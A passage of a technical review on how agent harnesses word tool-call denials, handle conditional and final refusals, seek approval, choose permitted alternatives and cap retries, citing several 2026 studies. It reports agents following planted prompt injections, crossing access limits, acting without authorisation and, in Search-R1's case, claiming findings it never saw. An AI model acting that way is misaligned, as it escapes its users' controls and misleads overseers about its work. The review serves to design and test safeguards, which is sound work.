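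Each reason a denial message leaves out can lead to another blocked call. If a call fails three independent requirements, listing all three in the first message means the agent is refused once before the call runs, instead of three times. Some calls do fail more than one check in practice. LeanGuard stopped 572 calls for lack of authority, of which 338 lacked the customer's confirmation and 268 concerned something the customer didn't own. These add up to 606, so at least 34 calls failed both checks.

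Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision procedure itself. In a harness, the rule engine should therefore supply the list of unmet requirements, and a language model should at most turn it into readable prose. A classifier's denial message is more likely to be incomplete, because there is no list to copy and the model has to generate an explanation of its own judgment.

### A next step the agent can carry out

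A suggested next step helps only if the agent can take it. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) covers 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. A next step was included in 949 of the messages, and half of those steps depended on something the server could not know, such as whether the caller had a terminal. For errors about login credentials, 62 of 67 steps were to run a terminal command, change a setting or visit a web page. An agent that can only call the server's tools cannot do any of these.

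Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models on 168 scenarios. Each scenario replayed a task up to a certain call, made the call fail, and let the agent continue after one of six error texts. The agents had no terminal, browser or clock. Xu and Wu ran each combination three times, for 15,120 trials. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent completed the task, for the three kinds of failure that the agent could not see in its own call.

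| Text the agent received | Missing permission | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 0% | 61% | 59% |
| The cause alone | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and a vague step, such as "Please re-authorize to continue." or "Wait before retrying." | 28% | 84% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| The cause and a call to the wrong tool | 0% | 81% | 66% |
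| The cause and a step the agent could not take | 0% | 45% | 8% |

Missing permission is the closest of these to a conditional denial. The service rejected calls to one tool until the agent logged in again with credentials it had used earlier in the conversation. When the message only reported missing permission, no agent recovered. When it named the login tool, the agents recovered in just over half of the trials.

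The agents were reasonable to stop when they lacked a permission, because they had no way to know that logging in again was an acceptable remedy. In many real systems, permission rules exist to prevent agents from trying to find ways to raise their own permissions. When a remedy is legitimate, the denial message has to make that clear.

The rate-limit column shows that an accurate explanation can reduce recovery. "Operation failed." led the agents to try again, which worked 59% of the time because the scenario did not enforce a wait. Stating the true cause cut recovery to 5% because the agents took it as a reason to stop. "Wait before retrying." hardly helped, since agents that can't wait couldn't act on it. Naming the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%.

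Asking for an impossible step did the most damage to GPT-6 Astra, the newest large model. When a login had expired, a message that asked for a terminal command lowered Astra's recovery rate from 75% to 6%, compared with a message that gave only the cause. GPT-5.5's rate fell by 18 points. Astra had the login tool but mostly left the repair to the user, for example by asking them to sign in. Xu and Wu call this literal compliance and suggest that newer models give more weight to written instructions. The evidence comes from 24 scenarios and one company's models, and GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model of the same generation, lost only 26 points.

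When the mistake was in the agent's call, such as a missing field or a number in the wrong format, the wording of the message made almost no difference. Recovery with every wording was within four points of recovery with "Operation failed.", presumably because the agent could see the mistake in its call.

Developers who connect to other people's servers can't rewrite the messages, but they can filter them. Xu and Wu had a small model delete every sentence that told the caller what to do, which raised recovery from expired logins from 45% to 82%. The same filter would hurt after a permission denial because it would delete the step the agent needs. A safer filter would remove only the steps that require something the agent doesn't have.

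### Returning the rule and the right data

When a call fails because its arguments came from the wrong source, the most useful response may be to point the agent to the right one. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this idea. The harness records each value that enters or leaves the agent (prompts, tool arguments and tool results) as rows in database tables, so a rule can check both the value and where it came from.

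In one example, a user asks an agent to buy again a shirt from an earlier order. While reading its email for a checkout code, the agent finds an advertisement telling it to buy another product, and it tries to do so. The system handles this in four steps:

1. The harness treats the proposed purchase as a new row in a table of purchases and checks it against the rules. One rule requires the product number to come from the user's order history.
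2. The check fails, so the harness blocks the purchase and returns the failed rule, a short explanation such as "Buy shirt from order history", and the name of the table that the product number should come from.
3. The agent writes a replacement as a database query that selects the product from that table.
4. The harness checks the new row in the same way, and either makes the purchase or returns the new violation.

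Summers and colleagues call this constraint-aware retry. They compared it with two simpler responses on AgentDyn, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. All three versions used Qwen3 235B and the same rules. Ending the run at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2% compared with having no defence. Returning "You have violated a security policy." and letting the agent continue lowered it by 10.5%. The specific message raised it by 6.5%, to 61% of tasks. Attacks almost never succeeded in any version, so the extra detail did not weaken the protection.

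The gain over having no defence makes sense because an undefended agent that follows a planted instruction may abandon the user's task, and the message sends it back to that task. An agent that breaks a rule without an attacker's help might gain less. The specific version also changed how the agent had to write its replacement call, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

A clear denial message can't make up for a bad rule. A language model wrote the rules for each task from a small set of hand-corrected examples. For one model, Kimi K2.5, the rules were so strict on another benchmark that they blocked safe actions and lowered success.

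### A search tool that refuses to answer

*Search Engines Never Say No* also compared several wordings, but for a tool that reported having no result, not one that denied permission. The study is still informative about final denials because the agent could not change the tool's response by meeting a requirement, and its best option was to stop and admit that it didn't know.

The seven agents answered 557 questions by searching a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each question ran twice, once with the full collection and once after the experimenters had removed every passage that contained the answer. An ordinary search tool returns its closest matches even when none of them helps, so the agent can't easily tell that the answer is missing. In the test, the tool refused every search on the second version of a question with one of five replies:

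- The bare reply was the token NULL_RESULT.
- The empty reply was a list with nothing in it.
- The explained reply added to the token that no reliable results were found and that the collection might not contain the information.
- The directive reply also suggested a different query, or answering "unknown".
- The soft reply returned the usual passages under a warning that they might be irrelevant.

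The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the agent declined to answer, averaged over the two sets of questions. For the last column, the search tool was unchanged, but a sentence added to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the agent to answer "unknown" when it had no evidence.

| Agent | Ordinary tool | Bare | Empty | Explained | Directive | Soft | System prompt instead |
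|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 90 | 91 | 94 | 97 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 50 | 49 | 57 | 81 | 29 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 2 | not run | 4 | 6 | 2 | 21 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | not run |

Qwen3-32B went from 31% with the ordinary tool to nearly 100% with the explained reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, went from 7% to 14%.

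Any clear refusal worked for the two Qwen models, and its wording added only a few points. Wording mattered much more for Haiku, and the sentence that offered "unknown" as an answer made the biggest difference. The soft warning failed almost everywhere, probably because the agent could still see passages and used them.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the refusal and answered from memory. With the explained reply, they were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on roughly 43%. They responded better to the system prompt, but still declined to answer at most about a fifth of the time. Builders using these models should therefore put any standing rule about refusals in the system prompt as well as in the message.

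Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search with rewards only for correct answers, almost never declined. After refusals, its searches per question rose from 2.9 to 4.6 on one set and from 3.5 to 5.2 on the other. In its reasoning, it also reported findings it had never seen. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote that it had found out who Laertes's father was.

Warning Qwen3-8B in the tool's description that a search might be refused had little effect on how often it declined to answer.

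Agents that heed refusals also heed mistaken ones. In one version of the experiment, a language model decided when the tool should refuse. When Haiku was the agent, this model refused at least one search on 52% of the answerable questions in HotpotQA, one of the two question sets, and the share Haiku answered correctly fell from 54% to 45%. A firmly worded denial from an unreliable check can therefore do more harm than a vague one.

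### Where better wording can help

These results seem to conflict with *Feedback That Backfires*, where a longer error message didn't change how likely small models were to repeat a failed call, because most of the effect came from the copied text of the call. Three differences between the experiments explain most of the disagreement.

The first is model size. The models in that study had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Among the LeanGuard models in that size class, only the smallest, at 0.8 billion, didn't recover more often with the hint, and it repeated refused calls just as often. The 2-billion-parameter model improved a great deal, so there's no sharp size cutoff.

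The experiments also measured different things. *Feedback That Backfires* measured how likely the agent was to repeat the failed call as its next action. In a recovery, the agent does something else first and then sends the same call again. The copy of the failed call in the transcript may even help, since it preserves the exact arguments.

Finally, most of the failed calls in that study contained mistakes that waiting or asking would not fix, whereas some denials in LeanGuard were conditional. All 14 extra recoveries must have come from conditional denials, because an agent can't recover from a final one. The message told the agent about an available action it might not have considered.

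After a final denial, wording can at most get the agent to stop sooner and report honestly. That benefit may be small. Many larger models already stop when they read an ordinary permission error, as Woo and colleagues found in their single-call tests, and the refusing search tool had little effect on three of the agents in the table. The main evidence that wording can matter here is Haiku, whose rate rose from 50% with the bare reply to 81% with the directive one. Sankar and colleagues' count of repeated calls combines conditional and final denials, so it doesn't show how much the hint reduced repeats after final ones.

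No denial message should quote the refused call, because quoting a failed call made the small models slightly more likely to repeat it. Telling the agent not to repeat the call isn't a reliable substitute for suggesting a useful next step.

### Two bare denials rewritten

Suppose a coding agent tries to push a fix to the main branch of a project. The project requires the tests to pass on that version and the user to approve the push, and the agent has done neither. The harness returns "Call not executed." A better message would be:

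> A rule blocked this push, and the main branch is unchanged. A push to main needs a passing test run on this commit and the user's approval. Neither is on record. Call run_tests, then call ask_user. Once the tests pass and the user approves, send the same push again.

The first sentence rules out an outage and a half-finished push. The message lists both requirements so that the agent doesn't run the tests and then get refused again for lack of approval. It names two tools that this agent has, and the harness should check the agent's tool list before including them. Without the last sentence, an agent that has learned not to repeat refused calls might look for another way to push.

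If the user says no, the requirement can no longer be met in this session, and the harness should switch to a message for a final denial.

Now suppose the agent tries to delete an archive that the company must keep. No one in the session can lift the rule, but the harness returns the same three words. The rewritten message would be:

> A rule blocked this deletion, and the archive is intact. The company must keep these files, so no command or program may delete, move or overwrite them, even if the user approves. Finish any work that does not depend on the deletion, and tell the user that the archive was not deleted and why.

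This version describes the forbidden effect because an agent told only that `rm` is blocked could conclude that `find` is allowed. It also rules out approval, so the agent has no reason to ask the user for it. The last sentence tells the agent what it can do instead, including ending the task with a truthful report.

The harness needs the kind of denial to choose between these two templates, but a rule engine may not record it. In LeanGuard's customer-service policies, bans are written as requirements, so an automatic message could tell the agent that cancellation "requires a refundable ticket", wrongly implying that the agent could get one. Rule writers should therefore mark each requirement with who can meet it and how, or note that nobody can.

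## Getting the agent to ask or take a permitted alternative

A good denial message includes the next step, but many don't, and rule writers can't foresee every case. When resending the call won't help, the agent has to choose between asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and using another permitted method. If it can't do any of these, it should stop and explain why.

### Permission, information or another method

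*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should check with the user, separates requests for approval from requests for missing information, which other tests tend to merge. An agent that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" needs approval for an action it has already identified. An agent that finds two files called final_report.pdf and asks which one to move may be allowed to move either, but needs to know which one the user means.

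After a denial, an agent's question helps only if it asks for what the call was missing. Asking which file the user means doesn't resolve a denial for lack of approval, and asking for approval doesn't supply a missing recipient.

| Situation after the denial | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Conditional, and the agent can meet the requirement with its own tools | Meet it, then send the same call |
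| Conditional, and only a person can meet the requirement | Ask for permission for that exact action |
| The call needs a fact the agent cannot look up | Ask for the fact |
| Final, but a permitted method gives the user what they asked for | Use it and tell the user |
| Final, and the permitted method is costly or changes the result | Ask which way to go |
| Final, and every route leads to the forbidden effect | Stop and explain |
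| The agent can't tell whether the denial is conditional or final | Ask what would lift it |

The fifth row matters, though it is easy to overlook because the alternative breaks no rule. Building substitutes nearly tripled the median cost of a run on two Boundary-Bench tasks, and a user might have preferred to open the blocked path or drop the task.

### When an alternative is permitted

An alternative to a refused call is permitted if it passes all of these checks:

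1. It does not bring about the effect that the rule forbids. The result counts here, not the tool.
2. It uses only the access that the agent received for this task.
3. It stays within what the user asked for.

In one of Pochampally's tasks, the agent may try to delete a draft report permanently, and the milder option is to move it to the Trash. Whether that option passes the first check depends on the effect the rule forbids. It passes if the rule exists to prevent the loss of files, because the user can restore the draft, but fails if the rule requires the draft to stay where colleagues can find it. An agent that knows only that "delete" is blocked can't tell which rule applies, so it should ask.

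The third check catches alternatives that no rule mentions. In another of Pochampally's examples, the agent considers moving a meeting to 3 pm, which is fine if the user asked for the move but not if the user only asked for a list of tomorrow's conflicts.

An alternative that does less than the refused call is often allowed, but it is a different action. Two reviewers compared a sample of agents' calls with the intended ones and judged all six narrower or safer versions to be safer but not equivalent. The agent should therefore tell the user about the substitution, even when it was the right choice.

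### The four modes in AC4A

Sharma and Grossman treat denials as normal in AC4A, their access-control system, because the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options. Besides Ask and Skip, AC4A has Infer and YOLO modes, and the developer sets one of the four through the agent's system prompt.

| Mode | What the agent is to do after a denial | Who grants the permission |
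|---|---|---|
| Ask | Request the missing permission and, if possible, report exactly which access AC4A refused | The user |
| Skip | Suggest a workaround that avoids the protected resource, or ask how to proceed | Nobody, unless the user decides to |
| Infer | Present the permissions that a language model thinks the action needs, and wait for confirmation | The user, from the model's draft |
| YOLO | Retry the action until it goes through | A language model, without the user |

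Sharma and Grossman consider Ask or Skip the most secure choice when the user writes the permissions by hand. Infer and YOLO are more convenient, but an attacker could use planted instructions to manipulate the model that writes the permissions. They describe YOLO as "not secure at all" beyond its log of the permissions added. They recommend it only where an audit trail is enough, or for experiments on how often an agent could have proceeded without the user.

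The mode is an instruction to the agent, and a separate program checks permissions, so an agent that ignores Ask mode and resends the call is still refused. YOLO mode removes that protection. The system grants whatever permissions the action seems to need, so a denial only delays the action. Unlike elsewhere, retrying works in this mode because the permissions change between attempts.

In Infer mode the user is the safeguard, so the draft has to be narrow enough for them to judge. Applications may round up their requirements, so an agent that needs calendar entries from 1 January to 15 February might request two whole months. Withdrawing access later can also be harder than it looks, because removing one permission doesn't remove access that another permission also covers.

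### Whether agents ask when they should

Pochampally tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. When the models only had to judge the action, they could choose to act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. For 48 of the scenarios, they also had to carry out the task with simulated tools.

Every model was less likely to end with a question when acting than to choose asking permission when judging. The drop ranged from 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 43.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which went from 47.5% to 4.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often when acting, at 20.0%. The cause of the drop is unknown because the two settings differed in several ways, and only the judging version mentioned permission. Even so, a developer can't count on an agent to ask just because the model says it should when questioned.

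The form of the question also affects what happens next. When an episode ended in a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" and let the agent continue. Pochampally did this 227 times across eight models.

| What the agent had asked | Continuations in which it then acted |
|---|---|
| A simple permission question | 97.5% |
| Permission mixed with a request for information | 75.0% |
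| A choice between alternatives | 65.0% |
| A question about timing | 33.3% |

A plain "yes" doesn't tell the agent which alternative the user wants, so asking again was often reasonable. An agent that needs only approval should ask one question that "yes" fully answers. If it also needs a fact, the interface should let the user approve and supply the fact, rather than offer only an approve button.

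Written rules work much better than leaving the decision to the model. In a separate test, Pochampally gave three models policies that stated when an action was allowed and when it needed approval. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each type of case) ranged from 97.3% to 100%. None attempted an unauthorised action, and the few wrong decisions were unnecessary questions. The cases were synthetic and gave the models every relevant fact, so the test shows that models can apply a clear rule, but not whether they would notice that it applies in the middle of a job.

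### What agents did after the user said no

Another part of DelegationBench tested what agents did after the user answered their request for approval. It used twelve task templates about files, calendars, messages and configuration. Each had an action that needed approval and a modified version of that action, such as a move to the Trash instead of a permanent deletion. After the agent asked, the user approved the action, refused it, or approved the modified version. A program then checked the recorded final state, so an agent couldn't pass by claiming to have complied.

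In 268 valid episodes with a refusal, no model took the denied action. The models came from five families, and the pooled rate could still be as high as 1.41%. This limit comes from the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating a rate from a count. With no events in n episodes, its upper end is

z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For 268 episodes, that gives 3.84 ÷ 271.84 = 1.41%. For a single family, with about 54 episodes, the limit is 6.64%.

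A low rate per denial can still produce a high rate per session. If the true rate were 1.41% and each denial were independent, an agent that received 20 denials during a long job would take a denied action at least once with probability 1 − 0.9859²⁰, or about 25%. The experiment doesn't show that the rate is that high, but it is too small to rule out that possibility.

The clean result also depends on the tasks being short. The user's "no" was still recent, whereas a harness may summarise a long session and lose the denial. An agent in a short task has also done little work that depends on the refused action. After two hours of building towards a release, the same refusal would keep the agent from finishing. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of its runs, and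 did so more often under ordinary pressure than under planted instructions.

Three of the twelve templates involved messages, but their prompts left out the message text. Agents given these prompts almost always asked again even when the user had approved, so their inaction after a refusal is weak evidence. Dropping these templates would raise the pooled limit to about 1.9% if the valid episodes were evenly spread across templates.

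Pochampally repaired the prompts for the approval and modification cases and ran them again. The GPT-5.6, Gemini and Qwen models carried out every approved action, but Claude did so in only 10 of 15 episodes and GPT-OSS in 6 of 15, asking again in the rest. With only 15 episodes per family, these rates are rough. When the user approved a modified version of the action, GPT-OSS carried out that version in 13 of 15 episodes and the other four families did so in all 15. Naming the permitted alternative seems to work well, at least when the user does it just before the agent acts.

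### Refused requests in coding agents

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a rules file, a page of instructions that coding agents read from the project folder, keeps agents within limits. The study tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, all with the vendors' permission prompts off. Each agent worked on small repositories with no rules file, the rules file, or a neutral file of similar length.

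Three of the limits involved requests to a simulated web service. In one set of tasks, the approved address refused the request with a 403 error, and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use". In another, the agent's access token did not work, and a destructive operation was available. In the third, the agent read an instruction to send its token elsewhere. In the versions with no file and with the rules file, which made up 90 runs, a program called a gate checked each request to the service against a fixed list.

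Agents tried to cross a limit in 5 of the 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. In three of them, the agent was responding to the planted instruction, not to a refusal. Only 1 of the 30 gated runs at the address that returned 403 included an attempt. OpenCode ran only DeepSeek, and no other agent used that model, so the cause could be either the model or the harness.

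Stopping was much more common than crossing. In the refused-address tasks with the gate in place, the agent stopped and reported the refusal in its final message in all 15 runs with no file and all 15 with the rules file. Without the gate, it did the same in 14 of 15 runs with the neutral file. No permitted method could finish those tasks, so stopping was the right response.

In the tasks with a destructive operation, agents asked a person for confirmation in 11 of 15 runs with no file, 8 of 15 with the rules file and 9 of 15 with the neutral file. If the rules file had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 11 and 8 would still occur by chance nearly half the time. Before the experiment, Dhuri set a minimum of 20 runs per version, but the credit for a fourth agent ran out, leaving only 15. Dhuri therefore gave no verdict on any of the comparisons at the limits.

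Dhuri had also planned to run the no-file and rules-file versions both with and without the gate, but an error in the launch script switched the gate on every time for both. The results therefore can't show whether the rules file changes how often agents succeed in crossing a limit. In the neutral-file version without the gate, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, 6 of them with OpenCode. The service refused the requests in 3 of those 7 runs.

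One behaviour did seem to change with the rules file, which told agents to use only the access given to them for the task. Without the file, OpenCode used other access in all five of its runs on the destructive tasks. With the file, it tried to do so in one of five, and the gate blocked it. The sample is small, but the rule is a written version of the second check for a permitted alternative.

A log search can easily undercount questions. In this study, Dhuri's automatic search found only 7 of the 28 runs in which an agent sought confirmation. Dhuri found the others in a later reading, after seeing which runs belonged to which version.

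### Switching to another tool after a failure

In the refused-address tasks, agents had no alternative to switch to. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here on how well agents find a working substitute. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, each a network of tool calls in which one tool's output feeds the next. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. At the simplest level, no tool has a substitute. At the next, several tools can do the same step. At the two hardest, whole groups of tools can replace one another.

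ToolMaze runs each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, for 2,000 cases. A fault is either an explicit error, such as HTTP 404, or a plausible-looking result with wrong contents, and it either disappears after the first call or lasts for the rest of the run. When the agent picks one tool from a set of substitutes, ToolMaze breaks that tool and leaves the others working. An agent recovers if it retries a temporary fault, finds another route around a permanent one, or stops when no route exists.

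The table gives average recovery rates for nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail. The second row is calculated from the published gaps between the two kinds of fault.

| What the agent sees | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| A plausible but wrong result | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The agents handled temporary errors well, since they only had to send the call again. They recovered less than half as often from permanent errors, which are closest to a final denial. They did best on tasks with one set of simple substitutes. As the networks grew more complex, they did worse and wasted more calls.

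A larger model is unlikely to fix this by itself. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point higher success rate on tasks without faults, but only a 4.9-point higher recovery rate. Adding the warning and some recovery strategies to the prompt improved every model's results, by 1.5% to 20.8%.

When a tool breaks in ToolMaze, nobody has forbidden its effect, so ToolMaze rewards an agent for finding another tool that does the same thing. After a denial, switching is correct only if the rule concerns the tool itself, for example because the company has retired it. If the rule forbids the effect, the agent should not use an equivalent tool. Training an agent to score well on ToolMaze could therefore make its behaviour after denials worse, unless the training also includes cases where it should not switch.

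### A standing instruction

The system prompt can tell the agent how to choose, so that it does not depend on each denial message being complete. For an agent with a user present, the instruction could be:

> If a tool call is denied, do not produce the same result another way. If the denial names a step you can take, take it and send the call again. If you need approval, ask for that one action in a question that "yes" fully answers, and wait. Once you have approval, act without asking again. If you need a fact, ask for it. You may use another method only if its result is allowed, it needs no access beyond what you were given for this task, and it does what the user asked. Tell the user if you change methods, and ask first if the new one would cost much more. If none of these options is available, stop and tell the user what was refused.

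Nobody has tested this wording. Its main advantage over a denial message is that it remains after a summary drops the denial, because the harness sends the system prompt with every request. Developers should still enforce the limits with a gate or permission check, because the instruction works only if the model follows it.

An unattended agent can't wait for an answer, so it should finish whatever work doesn't depend on the refused action and put its question in the final message, unless the harness can hand the run over to a person.

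## Setting retry limits and handing over to a person

Standing instructions and denial messages work only if the model acts on them. The harness runs every tool call, so it can also count calls and denials and stop the agent at a set number, whatever the model would have done next.

### Five kinds of cap

| Cap on | Loops it catches | Loops it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Verbatim retries | Retries with a trivially changed argument, and two refused calls in alternation if the cap counts only calls in a row |
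| Consecutive denials | Any unbroken run of refusals, whatever the tool or arguments | Refusals with a permitted call between them |
| Total denials | Refusals scattered through a session | Loops of calls that run but achieve nothing |
| Turns | Every loop that passes through the model | Retries inside one tool call, such as a package installer's |
| Tokens, money or time | Every loop, eventually | None, but it acts late and gives no hint of what went wrong |

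If an agent alternates between a denied push and an allowed status check, a cap of three consecutive denials never triggers, because each successful check resets the count. A cap of 20 total denials stops the agent after 20 pushes and 19 checks. At the average of $0.11 per step that TraceLab found, those 39 steps cost about $4.30.

A cap on identical calls can also stop an agent that correctly resends a call after meeting the call's requirement. The count should therefore restart after an event that could change the outcome, such as a reply from the user. Once an agent reaches the cap, the system must do something other than refuse the call again, since Qwen3-8B kept proposing the calls that DeLoop's blocker refused.

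A time limit should exclude the minutes an agent spends waiting for a person. Otherwise an agent that asks for permission may run out of time because of a slow reply.

Counters can fail in ways that are hard to notice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists such failures from building Crewroom, a desktop harness with a limit of about 100 steps per turn. In one, a code path continues the turn without advancing the step counter, so the agent never reaches the limit. In another, retry budgets multiply. The code that sends requests to the model provider tries three times, and the layer above it runs up to six rounds of those tries, for as many as 18 requests. Joshi's remedy is to state a limit on the total time and attempts for each failure, across all layers.

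### Loops that no cap covers

Most agent frameworks provide a limit, such as a maximum number of turns, but developers can leave it out, switch it off or attach it to the wrong loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues looked for loops without an effective limit in 6,549 open-source Python projects built on eight frameworks. They used static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to trace each path by which a model's output or a tool's result could trigger another model or tool call. The analysis then checked whether a limit covered the whole path.

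It flagged 74 loops. Two of the researchers reviewed each one and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

| Kind of unbounded loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents with no turn limit | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Agents that run, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 |

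All 68 lacked a firm limit, and in 26 the model decided when to stop. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, the code asks the model for a reply and, if the reply is empty, adds "Respond with a real output." and asks again, with no limit on retries, tokens or time. A limit can also be in the wrong place. If one agent evaluates another's work and sends it back for revision, a turn limit on the inner agent doesn't limit the number of revisions.

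The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, which probably understates how common such loops are. The tool detected only loops visible in the code's structure, so it would miss an agent that makes no progress within a generous limit. On the other hand, Hou and colleagues confirmed that these loops could run without end, not that any had done so. They didn't study denials separately, but a refusal that returns to the model as text can keep the same kind of loop going.

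### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), combines two of the caps. After a block, the agent reads the classifier's directive denial and keeps working. After three consecutive denials or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the model and turns to the user, according to Anthropic's engineering account.

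Anthropic gave the same two numbers in an August 2026 post, which it updated on 22 October. When it reaches a limit, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. A third-party guide from Arantic adds that approving the prompted action resumes auto mode, and that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials. Many users are now subject to these limits without having chosen them, because recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

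If nobody is present to ask, Claude Code terminates the process. According to Anthropic's guide to unattended runs, a failed run exits with a non-zero code, which a calling script can detect. The script can then alert someone. Locked-down scripts can instead use `dontAsk` mode, which denies without prompting, but these runs should have their own limit on turns or spending.

Mistaken blocks also count towards the limits. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent would reach twenty mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. Three in a row are more likely than that rate suggests, because the mistakes aren't independent. For example, an agent that needs a company server the classifier doesn't recognise may be blocked on every route to it. Anthropic's configuration guide treats repeated denials for one destination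 as a sign of missing context, and recommends adding the destination to the list of trusted infrastructure.

The guide also distinguishes soft-deny rules from hard-deny rules. A soft-deny rule allows an action if the user's message specifically describes it. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. A hard-deny rule blocks the action whatever the user writes, so the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic describes the same limits for both kinds of denial, although a message from the user can resolve only a soft one.

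### Alerting a person or ending the run

Two research systems allow the same number of attempts as auto mode's consecutive limit but respond differently when the agent uses them up. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 scenarios for office and customer-service agents. Three checks, each run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, examined every proposed call for bad arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary work. If a call failed the checks, the agent received all the feedback in one message and could retry up to twice. If the retries also failed, the system permanently blocked the call and sent a person an alert with the full history and feedback.

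In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer. Before each action, a second model judged whether the action was allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The agent could make up to three proposals from the same screen, and if the second model rejected all three, the run ended as a failure.

| System | Attempts allowed | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
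| Auto mode, user present | 3 in a row, or 20 denials in total | The user approves or refuses further actions |
| Auto mode, no user | The same | The process ends |
| Guardian Agent Bench | 3 for a call | The call stays blocked and a person gets the history |
| OSGuard | 3 from one screen | The run ends as a failure |

In Naik and colleagues' test with Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 that had passed without them. Most of the agent's mistakes were in how it used its tools, so the 20% recovery rate may not apply to permission denials.

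Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's results were less encouraging. On 45 tasks, the agent finished safely 62.2% of the time with or without the second model. Adding the second model reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%, and two runs (4.4%) ended at the limit. Without the second model, one of those two had been unsafe and the other had succeeded. With an alert, a person could have overruled the rejection and rescued the run that had succeeded, but someone has to be available to respond.

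Both studies tested only one limit, so neither shows whether three attempts is better than two or five.

### Why a denial limit is not a circuit breaker

Anthropic calls auto mode's limit a "circuit breaker", but software engineers use that term for a different mechanism, which protects a failing service. After several failures in a row, the program stops calling the service and waits. It then sends a test call and resumes normal traffic if the call succeeds. This mechanism relies on the service recovering by itself.

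Waiting doesn't change whether a rule allows a call, so a limit on denials should stay in force until something relevant changes, such as the user's approval or a corrected setting.

Joshi's harness makes a similar distinction among service errors. It never retries a failed login or a badly formed request, but after other faults it waits between half a second and about 32 seconds before trying again. If the service specifies a wait of more than about a minute, the harness treats this as a usage limit and does not retry.

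Some refusals are temporary, such as a ban on weekend deployments. The harness should tell the agent when the ban ends so that it doesn't keep retrying. A permission check can also fail. When auto mode's classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code denies the action without a verdict and labels it "Not run". Waiting may help in this case, because no rule has blocked the action.

### Choosing the number

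An agent should stop when the expected gain from another attempt is smaller than its cost:

p × V < c

Here p is the chance that the next attempt recovers the denied action, c is the cost of an attempt, and V is how much better recovering the action is than handing over now. V is small if a person is waiting at the keyboard and large if stopping would waste a long unattended run.

The logs of Sankar and colleagues give a rough estimate of p. They show 29 blocked calls per recovery with bare denials and 15 with a hint, but these figures include the first denial of each action, which no limit can prevent. The estimate needs the number of further attempts, which is the blocked calls minus the denied actions, plus the successful calls that ended in recovery. With bare denials, that is 983 − 620 + 34 = 397 attempts.

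| Agents and denial message | Further attempts | Recoveries | Share of further attempts that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, bare | 397 | 34 | 8.6% |
| All five models, rule and hint | about 240 | 48 | about 20% |
| 0.8 billion parameters, bare | 124 | 5 | 4.0% |
| 9 billion parameters, bare | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |

With bare denials, another attempt was worthwhile on average if a recovery was worth at least 12 attempts (397 ÷ 34). With the hint, that threshold fell to five. A better message therefore justifies a higher limit. A more capable model may too, although 9 recoveries are too few for a precise figure.

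These averages combine conditional and final denials, which need different limits. For a final denial, p is zero and the agent should not try again. If the harness doesn't know which kind it is dealing with, each failure makes a final denial more likely. Suppose a share q of denials are ones the agent can resolve, and that it resolves them with probability r on each attempt. After n further attempts have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

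p = r × q(1 − r)ⁿ ÷ (q(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − q)

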